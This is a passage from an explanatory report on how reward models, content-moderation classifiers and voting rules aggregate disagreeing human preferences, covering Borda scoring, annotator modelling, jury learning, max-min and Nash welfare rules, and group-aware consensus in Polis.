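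With more than two answers, the scores also depend on how the formula combines the comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theorem for an idealised case in which developers know how the population divides over every pair of answers and the reward model can give each answer any score. The model then ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer to another drawn at random from the candidates.

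If the model's predicted average win rate for an answer differed from the real one, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. At the optimum, then, the two rates must match for every answer. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer with the higher real win rate must also have the higher score.

This differs from following the majority. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a religious minority, and the candidates are a barbed joke, a gentle joke and a refusal. Of 100 annotators, 70 prefer them in that order, and the other 30 rank the gentle joke first, then the refusal, then the barbed joke. The developers then add a second refusal that differs only in wording, and annotators split evenly between the two refusals.

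| Answer | Average win rate with one refusal | Average win rate with two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Barbed joke | 70% | 70% |
| Gentle joke | 65% | 77% |
| Refusal | 15% | 27% each |

When the candidates include two refusals, the reward model ranks the gentle joke first, although 70% of annotators prefer the barbed one. The gentle joke wins because nobody ranks it below second place, while 30% put the barbed joke last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly accepted answers over those a narrower majority backs strongly, so it can protect a minority from an answer it detests. Critics object that it also rewards blandness. An answer that 30 people love and 70 dislike will rank low, however much it matters to the 30.

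The protection is also fragile. The gentle joke wins only because the options include two wordings of the same refusal, and with just one the barbed joke comes first. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 70 claim to prefer either refusal to the gentle joke, the gentle joke's win rate falls to 30% and the barbed joke wins again. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which restated the Borda result for RLHF, drew attention to this incentive.

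Many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. Each win rate then becomes 0% or 100%, and an answer's score depends on how many head-to-head majority contests it wins, which is the Copeland rule. This rule ranks the barbed joke first with either set of candidates, because 70 of the 100 prefer it to each alternative. The majority vote removes the duplicate's effect, but it also discards the preferences of the other 30.

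Real reward models only approximate either rule. They learn from a small sample of comparisons and must generalise to new prompts and answers, so a developer cannot assume that a particular compromise will score highest.

### What goes missing in practice

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed test posts, 405 (42.6%) were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so all three crowdworkers objected to the post but disagreed about how bad it was.

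The researchers think this shows that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between the two labels, but the evidence is modest. With only three pairs of labels to disagree over, an even spread would put up to a third of disputes at this boundary. Their significance test checks whether posts with some majority labels are disputed more often than others, not whether disputes concentrate at this boundary. Annotators did disagree more often on offensive posts (67.9%) than on normal ones (35.5%).

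The researchers make a better case that carelessness does not explain the splits. Annotators had highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 73% of boundary pairs with different labels, the two people's highlights overlapped substantially. Highlights overlapped about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Annotators who disagreed seem to have relied on the same words but drawn the line between labels in different places, although three votes per post cannot show whether each person would draw it there again.

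A classifier trained on the majority labels scored 80% on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% on disputed posts. Some drop was inevitable, because "correct" appears to mean matching the majority, and on a 2–1 split another three annotators could easily have produced a different majority. More worryingly, the classifier's confidence still averaged 71% on the disputed posts it got wrong, so a moderator looking at that number would have little reason to check them.

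Standard tests can hide the problem because they score a model against the same kind of majority label it learned from. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's ROC AUC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the evaluation accounted for annotators outside the majority.

The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. They trained a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment for everyone. On average, its predictions differed from White annotators' ratings by 0.87 points and from Black annotators' ratings by 1.12.

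*When the Majority is Wrong* used the same ratings to estimate what the people targeted by a comment think of it. One model identifies the group a comment targets. The rating model discussed earlier, which uses demographics and survey answers, then predicts how annotators from that group would rate the comment. The system's estimate of the group's average rating was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a baseline without annotator information. On comments that the targeted group found at least somewhat offensive, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.80.

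These figures measure prediction error, not how often the targeted group disagrees with the majority, so a platform cannot use them to work out how many rulings would change. An error of 0.80 is also large on a scale where one point separates "non-toxic" from "slightly toxic". The system can pick the wrong groups to consult, too. In a hand check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58.

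### Training on all the votes

The alternatives to majority labels differ in what developers must collect, what the model contains and what it returns for a new case.

| Method | Training data | Model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Share of votes for each label | One classifier | Predicted share of votes |
| One head per annotator | Every vote, with the voter's ID | Shared text model with a separate output layer per person | One predicted vote per annotator |
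| Jury learning | Every vote, with ID and group memberships | Shared text model plus learned profiles of people and groups | Predicted votes and verdict of a chosen jury |
| Distributional reward model | Comparisons of answers | One reward model | A distribution of scores per answer |
| Mixture reward model | Comparisons, ideally several per person | Several reward models with weights | One score per answer for each hidden group |

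Soft labels require the smallest change. A 2–1 vote becomes a training target of two-thirds "keep" and one-third "remove". Over many similar comments these targets average 70/30, and the classifier learns that split. Its output shows what share of people would object but not who they are, so 30 objectors from the targeted minority look the same as 30 scattered across the population.

On HateXplain, soft labels barely affected accuracy, which was 60.5% on boundary posts compared with 59.5% for majority labels. This is unsurprising, since a 70/30 prediction and a 100/0 prediction pick the same label, so accuracy against the majority is the wrong measure for a method meant to preserve the size of the minority. Confidence on wrong answers improved slightly, falling from 71% to 65%.

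Researchers have started to use better measures of how well models capture disagreement. *Learning With Disagreements* is a recurring competition in which teams build models for datasets that include individual annotators' labels. The second edition combined cross-entropy with a conventional score against a single label, but the third, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), drops single-label scoring. In one task, teams predict the distribution of labels and organisers measure the error, for example by Manhattan distance. If annotators split 70/30 and a model predicts 90/10, the Manhattan distance is 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4.

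In the other task, models must predict each annotator's choice. This matters for minority views because a model could correctly predict that 30% of annotators will object, and so score perfectly on the distribution, but still be wrong about which 30%.

### Modelling each annotator

To predict individual votes, developers need to know which votes came from the same person, but they don't need names. In 2021, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues favoured a design with a shared language model, which turns each post into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator, called a head, which converts those numbers into that person's predicted label. Each vote trains both the annotator's head and the shared model, so each head also benefits from votes on posts its annotator never saw.

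The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. They compared the heads' majority vote with the annotators' majority label. The vote scored 59.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms. A model trained directly on majority labels scored 57.3, so keeping the annotators' labels separate improved predictions even of the majority label. Eighteen completely separate models scored only 53.5, because each learned from only one person's labels. The heads added about two minutes to a 20-minute training run, and the spread of their predictions tracked disagreement among the annotators better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did.

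The method worked less well when annotators had supplied few labels. In a second dataset, 82 people had marked emotions in Reddit posts, and the heads beat majority training on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels each, and some had no positive examples of a given emotion in the training data, so their heads could not learn to detect it. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues left those 29 people out, the heads did better than majority training on four of the six emotions, although the two methods' score ranges still largely overlapped. Excluding more than a third of the annotators is an awkward remedy for a system meant to keep minority views.

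Results on HateXplain were more discouraging. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. Compared with training on majority labels, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 82.6% on posts where people agreed and fell from 57.9% to 54.5% on disputed ones, widening the gap from 22 to 28 points. On disputed posts whose majority label was "offensive", accuracy fell from 45% to 25%. They conclude that better training cannot solve the problem and that platforms should change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the hate/offensive distinction with a five-point harm scale and recruiting annotators from the communities concerned.

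This experiment doesn't show that separate heads fail, though changing data collection may well be a good idea. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged all 106 heads before scoring the model, and they acknowledge that averaging can erase minority predictions that individual heads had learned correctly. The averaged prediction matched a minority annotator on 31% of disputed posts, compared with 29% under majority training. The study shows that keeping votes apart inside a model achieves little if the platform averages them at the end. One clear benefit of the heads was that average confidence on boundary errors fell to 50%, and a platform could use that low confidence to send disputed posts to a human.

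A head for every person also becomes impractical with thousands of annotators. Xu and Jurgens describe newer models that instead learn an embedding for each annotator, a list of numbers that places people with similar labelling habits close together. The model can then use similar annotators' labels to help predict the judgements of someone with few labels. If it relies on those labels too much, it can miss how that person's judgements differ.

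In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, an entry in the competition, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid training anything for each person. They use in-context learning, which means putting worked examples in a language model's prompt for it to continue. They report that this predicts individual annotators' labels effectively and that combining the predictions gives competitive estimates of the distribution. The approach may suit people who have labelled only a little, although a handful of labels reveals little about anyone's standards, whatever the method. According to Xu and Jurgens, letting language models reason before they answer has had mixed results: one recent study found that it improved predictions of disagreement, while another found that long reasoning mostly determines the final answer and does not improve the predicted distribution.

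### Reward models with more than one score

A single reward score can hide disagreement just as a single label can. Suppose 70 people rate an answer +1 and 30 rate it −1, while all 100 rate a second answer +0.4. Both answers average +0.4, so a model that reports only the average cannot distinguish the divisive answer from the one everyone finds acceptable.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposed estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer. A developer could then avoid answers that might score very badly, even if their average score is good. In the experiments, the method detected "hidden context", influences on people's choices that the training data leave out. It also made chatbots significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. However, hidden context is broader than disagreement between groups, and resistance to jailbreaks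 does not show that a minority's preferences survived. A wide distribution may also reflect people's inconsistent choices, which the repeat questions described earlier would help to separate from lasting views.

A mixture reward model assumes that the population contains several hidden groups, each with its own scores. With two groups, the probability that a random annotator prefers A to B is:

P = w₁ × P₁(A preferred to B) + w₂ × P₂(A preferred to B)

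The weights w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the population. In the joke example, training might recover one group with weight 0.7 that scores the barbed joke highest and another with weight 0.3 that scores it lowest. Developers need several comparisons from the same person to recover the groups reliably, because many different mixtures can produce the same pooled win rates. If a group is so small that few of its members took part, training may merge it into a larger one. Even when training recovers both groups correctly, the developer still has to decide which ranking to follow.

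### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning so that developers would have to make that choice openly. It uses annotator embeddings and produces a verdict in four steps:

- Someone allocates seats on a jury, usually 12. A seat can specify one characteristic, such as "Black", or several, such as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The allocation can also change with the subject of the comment.
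- The system fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator who fits the description.
- A model predicts how each juror would rate the comment. It combines the text with what it has learned about that annotator and the groups she belongs to.
- The system averages the 12 predicted ratings, repeats the process with 100 sampled juries and takes the median of the 100 averages. In the toxicity test, a median of 1 or more counted as toxic.

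This "median of means" limits the influence of an unusual jury or a badly predicted juror, but not the influence of a mistake that affects most jurors. The system also reports how many of the sampled juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

How seats are allocated can decide the verdict. Suppose the predicted ratings of a joke average 1.6 among members of the targeted minority and 0.6 among everyone else. If the minority gets four of the 12 seats, roughly its share of the population, the jury's average is 0.93 and the joke stays up. With five seats, the average is 1.02 and the joke counts as toxic. The interface can find the smallest change to the jury that would flip the verdict.

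The model predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 on the 0 to 4 scale, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.81 for a version given annotators' groups but not their identities. The difference in error between Black and Asian annotators almost disappeared (0.65 and 0.62, compared with 1.12 and 0.83). For 550 panels of ten people who had actually rated the same comment, the model's prediction of the panel's average rating was off by 0.27.

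To find out whether juries would change rulings, the researchers asked 18 online community moderators to each design a jury, and analysed 16 of the designs. Compared with the original dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, 13.6% of decisions flipped between toxic and non-toxic. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments that flipped, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

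However, the 13.6% comes from comparing jury learning with the standard classifier, so it combines the effect of choosing different jurors with the effect of using a better model. Some of those decisions might have flipped even if the jury had matched the original annotators. Comparing two different juries using the same model would separate the effects.

Jury learning also runs short of annotators from small groups. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few people in the dataset matched them. A platform can reserve six seats for a small religious minority, but if only a handful of its members have labelled data, the same few people will fill those seats in every sampled jury. The interface rejects such requests and prompts the developer to collect more data. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that this may burden members of a targeted group,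 who would be asked to read abuse about themselves.

Someone still has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could exclude a relevant group or pick racist jurors. *When the Majority is Wrong* adds that even a well-meaning person may not recognise whom a comment targets, or may favour jurors likely to confirm her own view. Its own system chooses jurors automatically, but it identifies the right groups 58% of the time, so it would often choose the wrong jurors. A developer also still has to decide that the targeted group is the one to consult.

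Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders test other compositions. They also suggest a procedure for contesting how jurors are selected, similar to the one US courts use when a lawyer appears to have removed jurors for an impermissible reason. They warn that a platform could otherwise use a jury to avoid taking a position, then blame the jury for unpopular rulings.

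## Voting and weighting rules for one shared decision

The person who allocates jury seats and the developer who averages the jurors' predicted ratings both help decide whose view prevails. When one outcome applies to everyone, an aggregation rule has to turn the 70/30 split into a single decision. Applying each rule to the same disagreement shows how sharply the rules differ in how they treat the 30% minority.

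Suppose the platform can keep a disputed type of joke (X), put it behind a warning (Y) or remove it (Z). Group A, with 70% of stakeholders, values these options at 1, 0.7 and 0. Group B, with the other 30%, values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. Everyone within a group has the same values and, for now, reports them honestly.

| Rule | What it selects | Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
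| Majority | Option that more than half put first | X | 1 | 0 |
| Average | Highest 0.7 × A's value + 0.3 × B's value | X | 1 | 0 |
| Borda | Most points, with one point per ballot for each option ranked below | X | 1 | 0 |
| Max-min | Option whose lowest group value is highest | Y | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Nash welfare | Highest (A's value)^0.7 × (B's value)^0.3 | Y | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Random voter | First choice of one randomly chosen person | X 70%, Z 30% | 0.7 on average | 0.3 on average |
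| Maximal lottery | Lottery that no other lottery beats in expected votes | X for certain | 1 | 0 |

Only max-min and Nash welfare select the warning. Compared with keeping the jokes openly, the warning lowers utility by 0.3 for each member of A and raises it by 0.6 for each member of B.

Majority voting can leave no winner when three or more options split the vote, so platforms often choose the option with the most first choices instead. With that change and a way to break ties, every rule in the table always returns an answer. None of them delays a case until the two groups agree, as a veto or a requirement for cross-group approval would.

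### Majorities, averages and weights

A majority vote records only first choices, so B's ballots cannot show that it finds the warning tolerable. Voters gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel, because the ballot doesn't record it, but the choice of options listed can change the result. If A's votes split equally among three wordings of "keep", each gets about 23%, and removal comes first with 30%.

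The average takes strength of feeling into account. The average scores are 0.70 for X, 0.67 for Y and 0.30 for Z. If X is chosen over Y, then for every 100 people, A's 70 members gain 0.3 each (21 in total) and B's 30 members lose 0.6 each (18 in total), so a large group can outweigh a smaller one that has twice as much at stake per person.

A small change in weights would reverse this result, because the warning wins once B's weight passes one third. That can happen without anyone intending it. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, points out that people who supply more data count for more unless developers correct for it. If B's members supplied 34% of the ratings, the warning would win under an uncorrected average.

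Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development, and that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should set those weights. This would make the choice of weights visible. But the council also needs a rule for its own votes, so at some point somebody has to set a starting rule without a vote.

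Borda gives X 1.4 points per voter, Y 1.0 and Z 0.6. If B's members falsely rank Y, the warning, first, it rises to 1.3 and still loses. But if they also get a second wording of "remove" onto the list, Y beats X by 2.3 to 2.1. Adding the second wording without the false ranking would leave X the winner. Borda needs no group boundaries, so nobody can manipulate it by redrawing them.

### Protecting the worse-off group

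Max-min ranks options by the value each gives its least satisfied group. That value is 0 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y, the warning, wins. The calculation doesn't include group size. If B were one person in 100, the warning would still win, and 99 people would give up 0.3 each so that one could gain 0.6.

If the platform can also use lotteries, under max-min it would show the warning with probability 10/11 and remove the joke with probability 1/11, because this raises the lower of the two expected values from 0.60 to 0.64. Group A's expected value drops from 0.70 to 0.64, so the majority loses more than it does when the platform must choose one of the three options outright.

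Nash welfare raises each group's value for an option to the power of that group's population share, then multiplies the results. Y, the warning, scores 0.67, while X and Z score 0 because each is worth nothing to one of the groups. Unlike max-min, Nash welfare gives a larger group more influence. If B valued X at 0.3 instead of 0, X would score 0.70 and beat Y, but max-min would still choose Y.

Both rules depend on somebody offering a compromise. If the only options are "keep" and "remove", each is worth 0 to one of the groups, so both rules produce a tie. Group A can also create a tie on purpose by claiming the warning is worth 0 to it. All three options then score 0, and if the platform breaks ties by the average, A gets X.

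How the platform draws group boundaries can also undo the protection. Suppose it divides stakeholders by region instead, and every region contains the same 70/30 mix. Each region's average values for the three options are then 0.70, 0.67 and 0.30, so max-min and Nash welfare calculated from those averages both choose X. The platform could announce that it protects the worst-off group and still give B nothing. Calculating Nash welfare from each person's own values avoids this problem because it doesn't use groups.

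The values are hard to obtain. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes proofs that developers cannot determine from one comparison per annotator which of two answers a more egalitarian rule should prefer. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions, but even then the scores have no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 1 to all of B's scores changes none of its predictions. But that shift would make B's values 1, 1.6 and 2, and max-min would switch from Y to X. Developers therefore have to set a zero point for each group, and their choice can decide the outcome.

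### Leaving the decision to chance

Under the random-voter rule, which economists call random dictatorship, the platform picks one person at random and adopts their first choice. An option's probability of being chosen therefore equals the share of people who put it first. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's ballot matters only if the platform picks that person. Changing how people are divided into groups doesn't affect the probabilities, but recruiting extra supporters into the pool does.

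The rule gives B a 30% chance of its favourite outcome, but it never chooses the warning, because nobody ranks the warning first. This is wasteful in the example, because choosing the warning for certain would give A the same value as a random voter's choice gives on average, 0.7, and would raise B's value from 0.3 to 0.6.

A maximal lottery can also choose at random, but it starts from pairwise votes. The majority margin of X over Y is the share of people who prefer X minus the share who prefer Y. A lottery is maximal if an option drawn from it has an expected margin of at least zero against an option drawn from any other lottery. Since 70% of people prefer X to each alternative, X has a margin of 0.4 over both. Any lottery that sometimes chooses Y or Z would lose to one that always chooses X, so the maximal lottery always chooses X and B gets nothing.

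Chance enters only when no option beats all the others. Suppose the population divides differently:

- 40% rank X first, then Y, then Z.
- 35% rank Y first, then Z, then X.
- 25% rank Z first, then X, then Y.

Then 65% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z and 60% prefer Z to X. These majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives X a 50% chance, Y 20% and Z 30%. People can exploit this lottery by misreporting their preferences. If members of the largest group value X, Y and Z at 1, 0.7 and 0, they get 0.64 on average when they report honestly. If they claim to rank Y first, Y beats both alternatives and wins for certain, so they get 0.7.

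Developers can apply the same idea to a chatbot through Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that would not lose to any rival model's in pairwise votes. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare.) According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, when developers see only anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries have essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare. But that guarantee does not protect B, because average welfare is the standard by which X beats the warning in the example.

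### When groups exaggerate

Under the average rule, B can gain by lying. If its members value the warning at 0.6 but report 0.8, Y scores 0.73 and beats X. A can respond by reporting 0 for the warning, which cuts Y's score to 0.24. Because reports are capped at 1, A's seventy members will outweigh B's thirty if both groups exaggerate.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a similar pattern in a proposed method for programming self-driving cars. The method builds on the Moral Machine, which asked millions of people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the possible outcomes, averages the lists, and has the car apply the average. Feffer and colleagues modelled a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group, and calculated how often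 the minority would prevail when the groups disagreed.

Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more often. By the paper's formulas, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputed cases if the two groups agree on half of all cases, and about 13% if they agree on only one case in six.

Strategic reporting makes matters worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can misreport its own preferences so that the average exactly matches its true ones. So in any stable outcome, where neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists if and only if the groups agree on at least about one case in seven.

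These results assume that people know the relative size of each group and the direction of the average. Annotators who compare chatbot answers in private rarely know either, but organised groups on a platform that publishes its rulings could work out both.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's incentive to lie. But the majority then wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, one of the alternatives that Feffer and colleagues discuss, is both proportional and resistant to lying, though they report the objection that it leaves too much to chance.

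A voting rule trained to resist manipulation could still be vulnerable to strategies that its training missed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews similar attempts to make auctions resist manipulation, in which researchers train neural networks to set prices and penalise them whenever a search finds a false bid that would profit the bidder. If the search misses some of these bids, the auction looks safe during training but fails against a bidder who searches harder.

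### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1950. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
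- No single person's ranking always determines the collective one.

Pairwise majority voting meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle, like the one among X, Y and Z, instead of a consistent ranking. Borda always produces a consistent ranking but breaks the second condition, so in the previous section's example, adding a second wording of a refusal could change the winner.

A group with conflicting preferences can still reach a decision despite the theorem. Borda always returns an answer, and a platform may reasonably accept that the answer can depend on which options are listed. The theorem does not cover lotteries, decisions between only two options, or rules that compare how strongly different people feel. Max-min, Nash welfare and the average are rules of this last kind, so the theorem does not apply to them, provided that B's 0.6 and A's 0.7 are comparable.

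Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply when preferences have enough structure. "Keep", "warn" and "remove" lie on a line from permissive to strict, and each group likes an option less the further it is from the group's favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and pairwise majority voting on them never produces a cycle. In the original example, it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and B still gets nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why minorities lose, and avoiding it doesn't help them.

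Under the related Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any voting rule that uses no chance and can produce at least three outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting their preferences, which is known as strategic voting. An and Du note that guarantees in this field usually describe the worst case. The theorem shows that an opportunity to manipulate exists, but not how often it arises or whether anyone would notice it. *Whose?* concludes that no system can meet every standard of fairness, so designers should state openly which ones they have given up.

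### Winning three cases in ten

A group that loses one decision may accept the process more readily if it wins others. Proportionality across decisions means that a group with 30% of the people gets its way in about 30% of comparable cases on which the groups disagree.

A single yes/no decision cannot be proportional in this sense. The platform either removes the joke or keeps it, so B gets everything it wants or nothing. The platform can give B a 30% chance of winning, or make the decision divisible, for example by adding a warning as a third option or ruling separately for each forum.

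Choosing a random voter to decide each dispute gives B three wins in ten on average, but B has about a 3% chance of winning none of the ten and a 15% chance of winning at most one. A running account of credits always produces a decision and gives B exactly three of the ten. In each dispute, A earns 0.7 of a credit and B earns 0.3. The group with more credit decides the dispute, then loses one credit. If A, the majority, wins ties, B decides the second, sixth and ninth disputes.

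The credit account is easy to exploit if some disputes matter more than others. Whoever decides which cases are comparable could include many trivial ones and let B win those. A group could also pretend to oppose something it doesn't care about, so that the other side has to spend credit on it. The platform also has to recognise B as a group, because if it gave the credits to regions with the same 70/30 mix, and each region decided by majority, A would win every time.

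Proportionality also conflicts with treating like cases alike, since removing three of ten identical jokes would be arbitrary. It is easier to defend when the disputes are similarly important but about different things, such as how to rule on ten different types of comment.

### Food donations and repeated decisions

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to let stakeholders build a system that repeatedly decides how to allocate donated food. Feffer and colleagues describe how volunteers at a nonprofit compared pairs of options to build machine-learning models of their preferences, and the system combined these models by Borda count.

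Borda suits this task because it always produces a ranking, so donations don't have to wait for the volunteers to agree. Their disagreements may also do less lasting damage here than on the platform. The possible recipients change with each donation, so a minority's favourite can win when it is the majority's second choice or when the majority is divided. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a minority's favourites will win in proportion to its size.

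Other researchers soon applied participatory methods to rationing medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and breaking ties in kidney exchanges. Feffer and colleagues reviewed this work in 2023 and found that few papers dealt with stakeholders whose values conflict.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that pairwise questions can also omit information people need to answer them. Suppose a volunteer wants a third of all donations to go to the eastern side of a city. Her choice between two food banks for a single delivery should depend on where the other deliveries went, but the question doesn't include that. Flanigan and Si prove that some preferences of this kind cannot be detected from any number of case-by-case comparisons. A developer who wants to know whether people favour proportionality therefore has to ask about the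 whole rule. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people state their priorities directly, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons.

### Training a language model for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to language models. The method first fits a mixture reward model, of the kind described in the previous section, by alternating between estimating which people belong in the same group and estimating what each group wants. It then trains the language model to increase the reward of the group whose average reward is currently lowest, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

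They also proved that a group with distinctive preferences must get less from a single reward model than from a model trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive and smaller when the group makes up more of the population. Its formula includes the factor 1 minus the group's share of the population, which is 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A.

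Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated the problem with film reviews. Most annotators wanted positive text and did not care about length, while a minority wanted concise text and did not care about sentiment. A language model trained on a single reward model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. Max-min training did better in their experiments with GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. But a short, positive review would please both groups, so the task tests whether training overlooks a minority, not whether it can settle a real conflict, such as whether to keep or remove a joke.

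Max-min training also works badly for small groups, which probably need it most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. The trained model's scores for the minority got worse as the minority's share of the data fell. They came close to the majority's scores only once that share reached roughly 20%.

The method learns each group's reward model only from that group's comparisons, so a small group gets an inaccurate one. The theoretical bound on the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 30 comparisons instead of 3,000 has a bound about ten times as large. Max-min may then give priority to the small group based on a badly wrong estimate of what it wants.

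Mukherjee and colleagues propose using everyone's data to learn the traits that the groups share, and each group's own data only to estimate how much weight it puts on those traits. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% compared with ordinary max-min training. The method should help most where the groups have a lot in common. If a religious minority recognises a threat that nobody else notices, other people's comparisons will contain little information about that threat. The analysis assumes that developers know which group each annotator belongs to, although they could use a clustering algorithm to infer the groups instead.

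### Reducing many rankings to a few

A developer cannot train a reward model for every person in a population, so she has to choose a few to represent everyone. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as reducing n people's rankings to k. Its basic principle is that a view held by at least t × n/k people should appear in at least t of the k rankings.

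With 100 stakeholders and three rankings, each place represents 33.3 people. B has only 30, so the principle doesn't guarantee it a place, and all three rankings may put X first. With four rankings, each place represents 25 people, so at least one ranking must put Z first. Whether B is guaranteed a place therefore depends on the developer's choice of k.

The paper defines three versions of the principle, which preserve different things:

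- Positional proportionality preserves how often each option appears near the top. If Z is among the top two options in at least t × n/k of the original rankings, it must be among the top two in at least t of the new ones. The same applies to every option and every position.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions preserves blocs. If at least t × n/k people rank the same set of options above all others, in any order, then at least t of the new rankings must do so too.
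- Pairwise proportionality preserves comparisons. If at least t × n/k people prefer X to Y, then at least t of the new rankings must put X above Y.

One efficient algorithm always achieves positional proportionality, and another always achieves proportionality for solid coalitions. But the researchers show that for any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, some set of rankings has no compressed version that satisfies pairwise proportionality.

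Their simplest proof concerns reducing four people's rankings to two. If all four people prefer one option to another, both new rankings must place it higher. If only two or three prefer it, at least one new ranking must place it higher. Some of these requirements form loops, such as P above Q, Q above R and R above P. No single ranking can satisfy a whole loop, so the two new rankings have to divide each loop's requirements between them. The researchers link four loops so that any ranking that follows the unanimous preferences will, in at least one loop, meet none of the requirements it can leave to the other ranking. The other ranking would then have to satisfy that entire loop, which is impossible.

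This example needs 24 options. An exhaustive search of cases with up to seven options found no failures in reducing four rankings to two, so the problem may be rare in small cases.

Two kinds of structure in people's preferences rule it out. If preferences are single-peaked, the developer can satisfy all three versions at once. If they are single-crossing, people can be lined up, for instance from most permissive to strictest, so that for any pair of options the preference switches at most once along the line. She can then satisfy the pairwise and solid-coalition versions using only rankings that real people gave. The keep, warn and remove example has both structures. Preferences over a chatbot's answers may have neither, since people can disagree about humour, accuracy and offence at the same time.

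The researchers acknowledge other obstacles to using these results in training. Annotators often compare only a few pairs of answers instead of ranking all of them. A developer still has to turn each compressed ranking into a reward function that a model can learn, and also needs a rule for combining the k reward models whenever everyone must receive the same outcome.

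## Selecting options that opposed groups both accept

The rules in the previous section depend on how many people want an option or how much each group values it. Bridging also depends on whether an option's supporters usually disagree with each other, so 60 supporters from one camp count for less than 60 drawn from both. Community Notes on X and Polis, an online platform for public consultations, have both applied this idea to large numbers of people.

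### Group-aware consensus in Polis

People who take part in a Polis consultation write short comments and vote on each other's. As Blair, de Raaij and colleagues explain in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), Polis turns these votes into a ranking in four steps:

1. It estimates the votes people did not cast, since nobody votes on every comment.
2. It places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together.
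3. It uses a clustering algorithm to divide the map into opinion groups.
4. It multiplies each comment's approval rates in the different groups. The product is the comment's group-aware consensus.

Suppose the platform consults its stakeholders about the disputed jokes, and Polis finds two opinion groups, A with 70% of the participants and B with 30%. In group A, 90% approve of keeping the jokes up without a warning, but only 20% of group B do. Putting the jokes behind a warning is acceptable to 60% of each group. Keeping them up without a warning has higher overall approval, 69% to 60%, but its group-aware consensus is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the warning.

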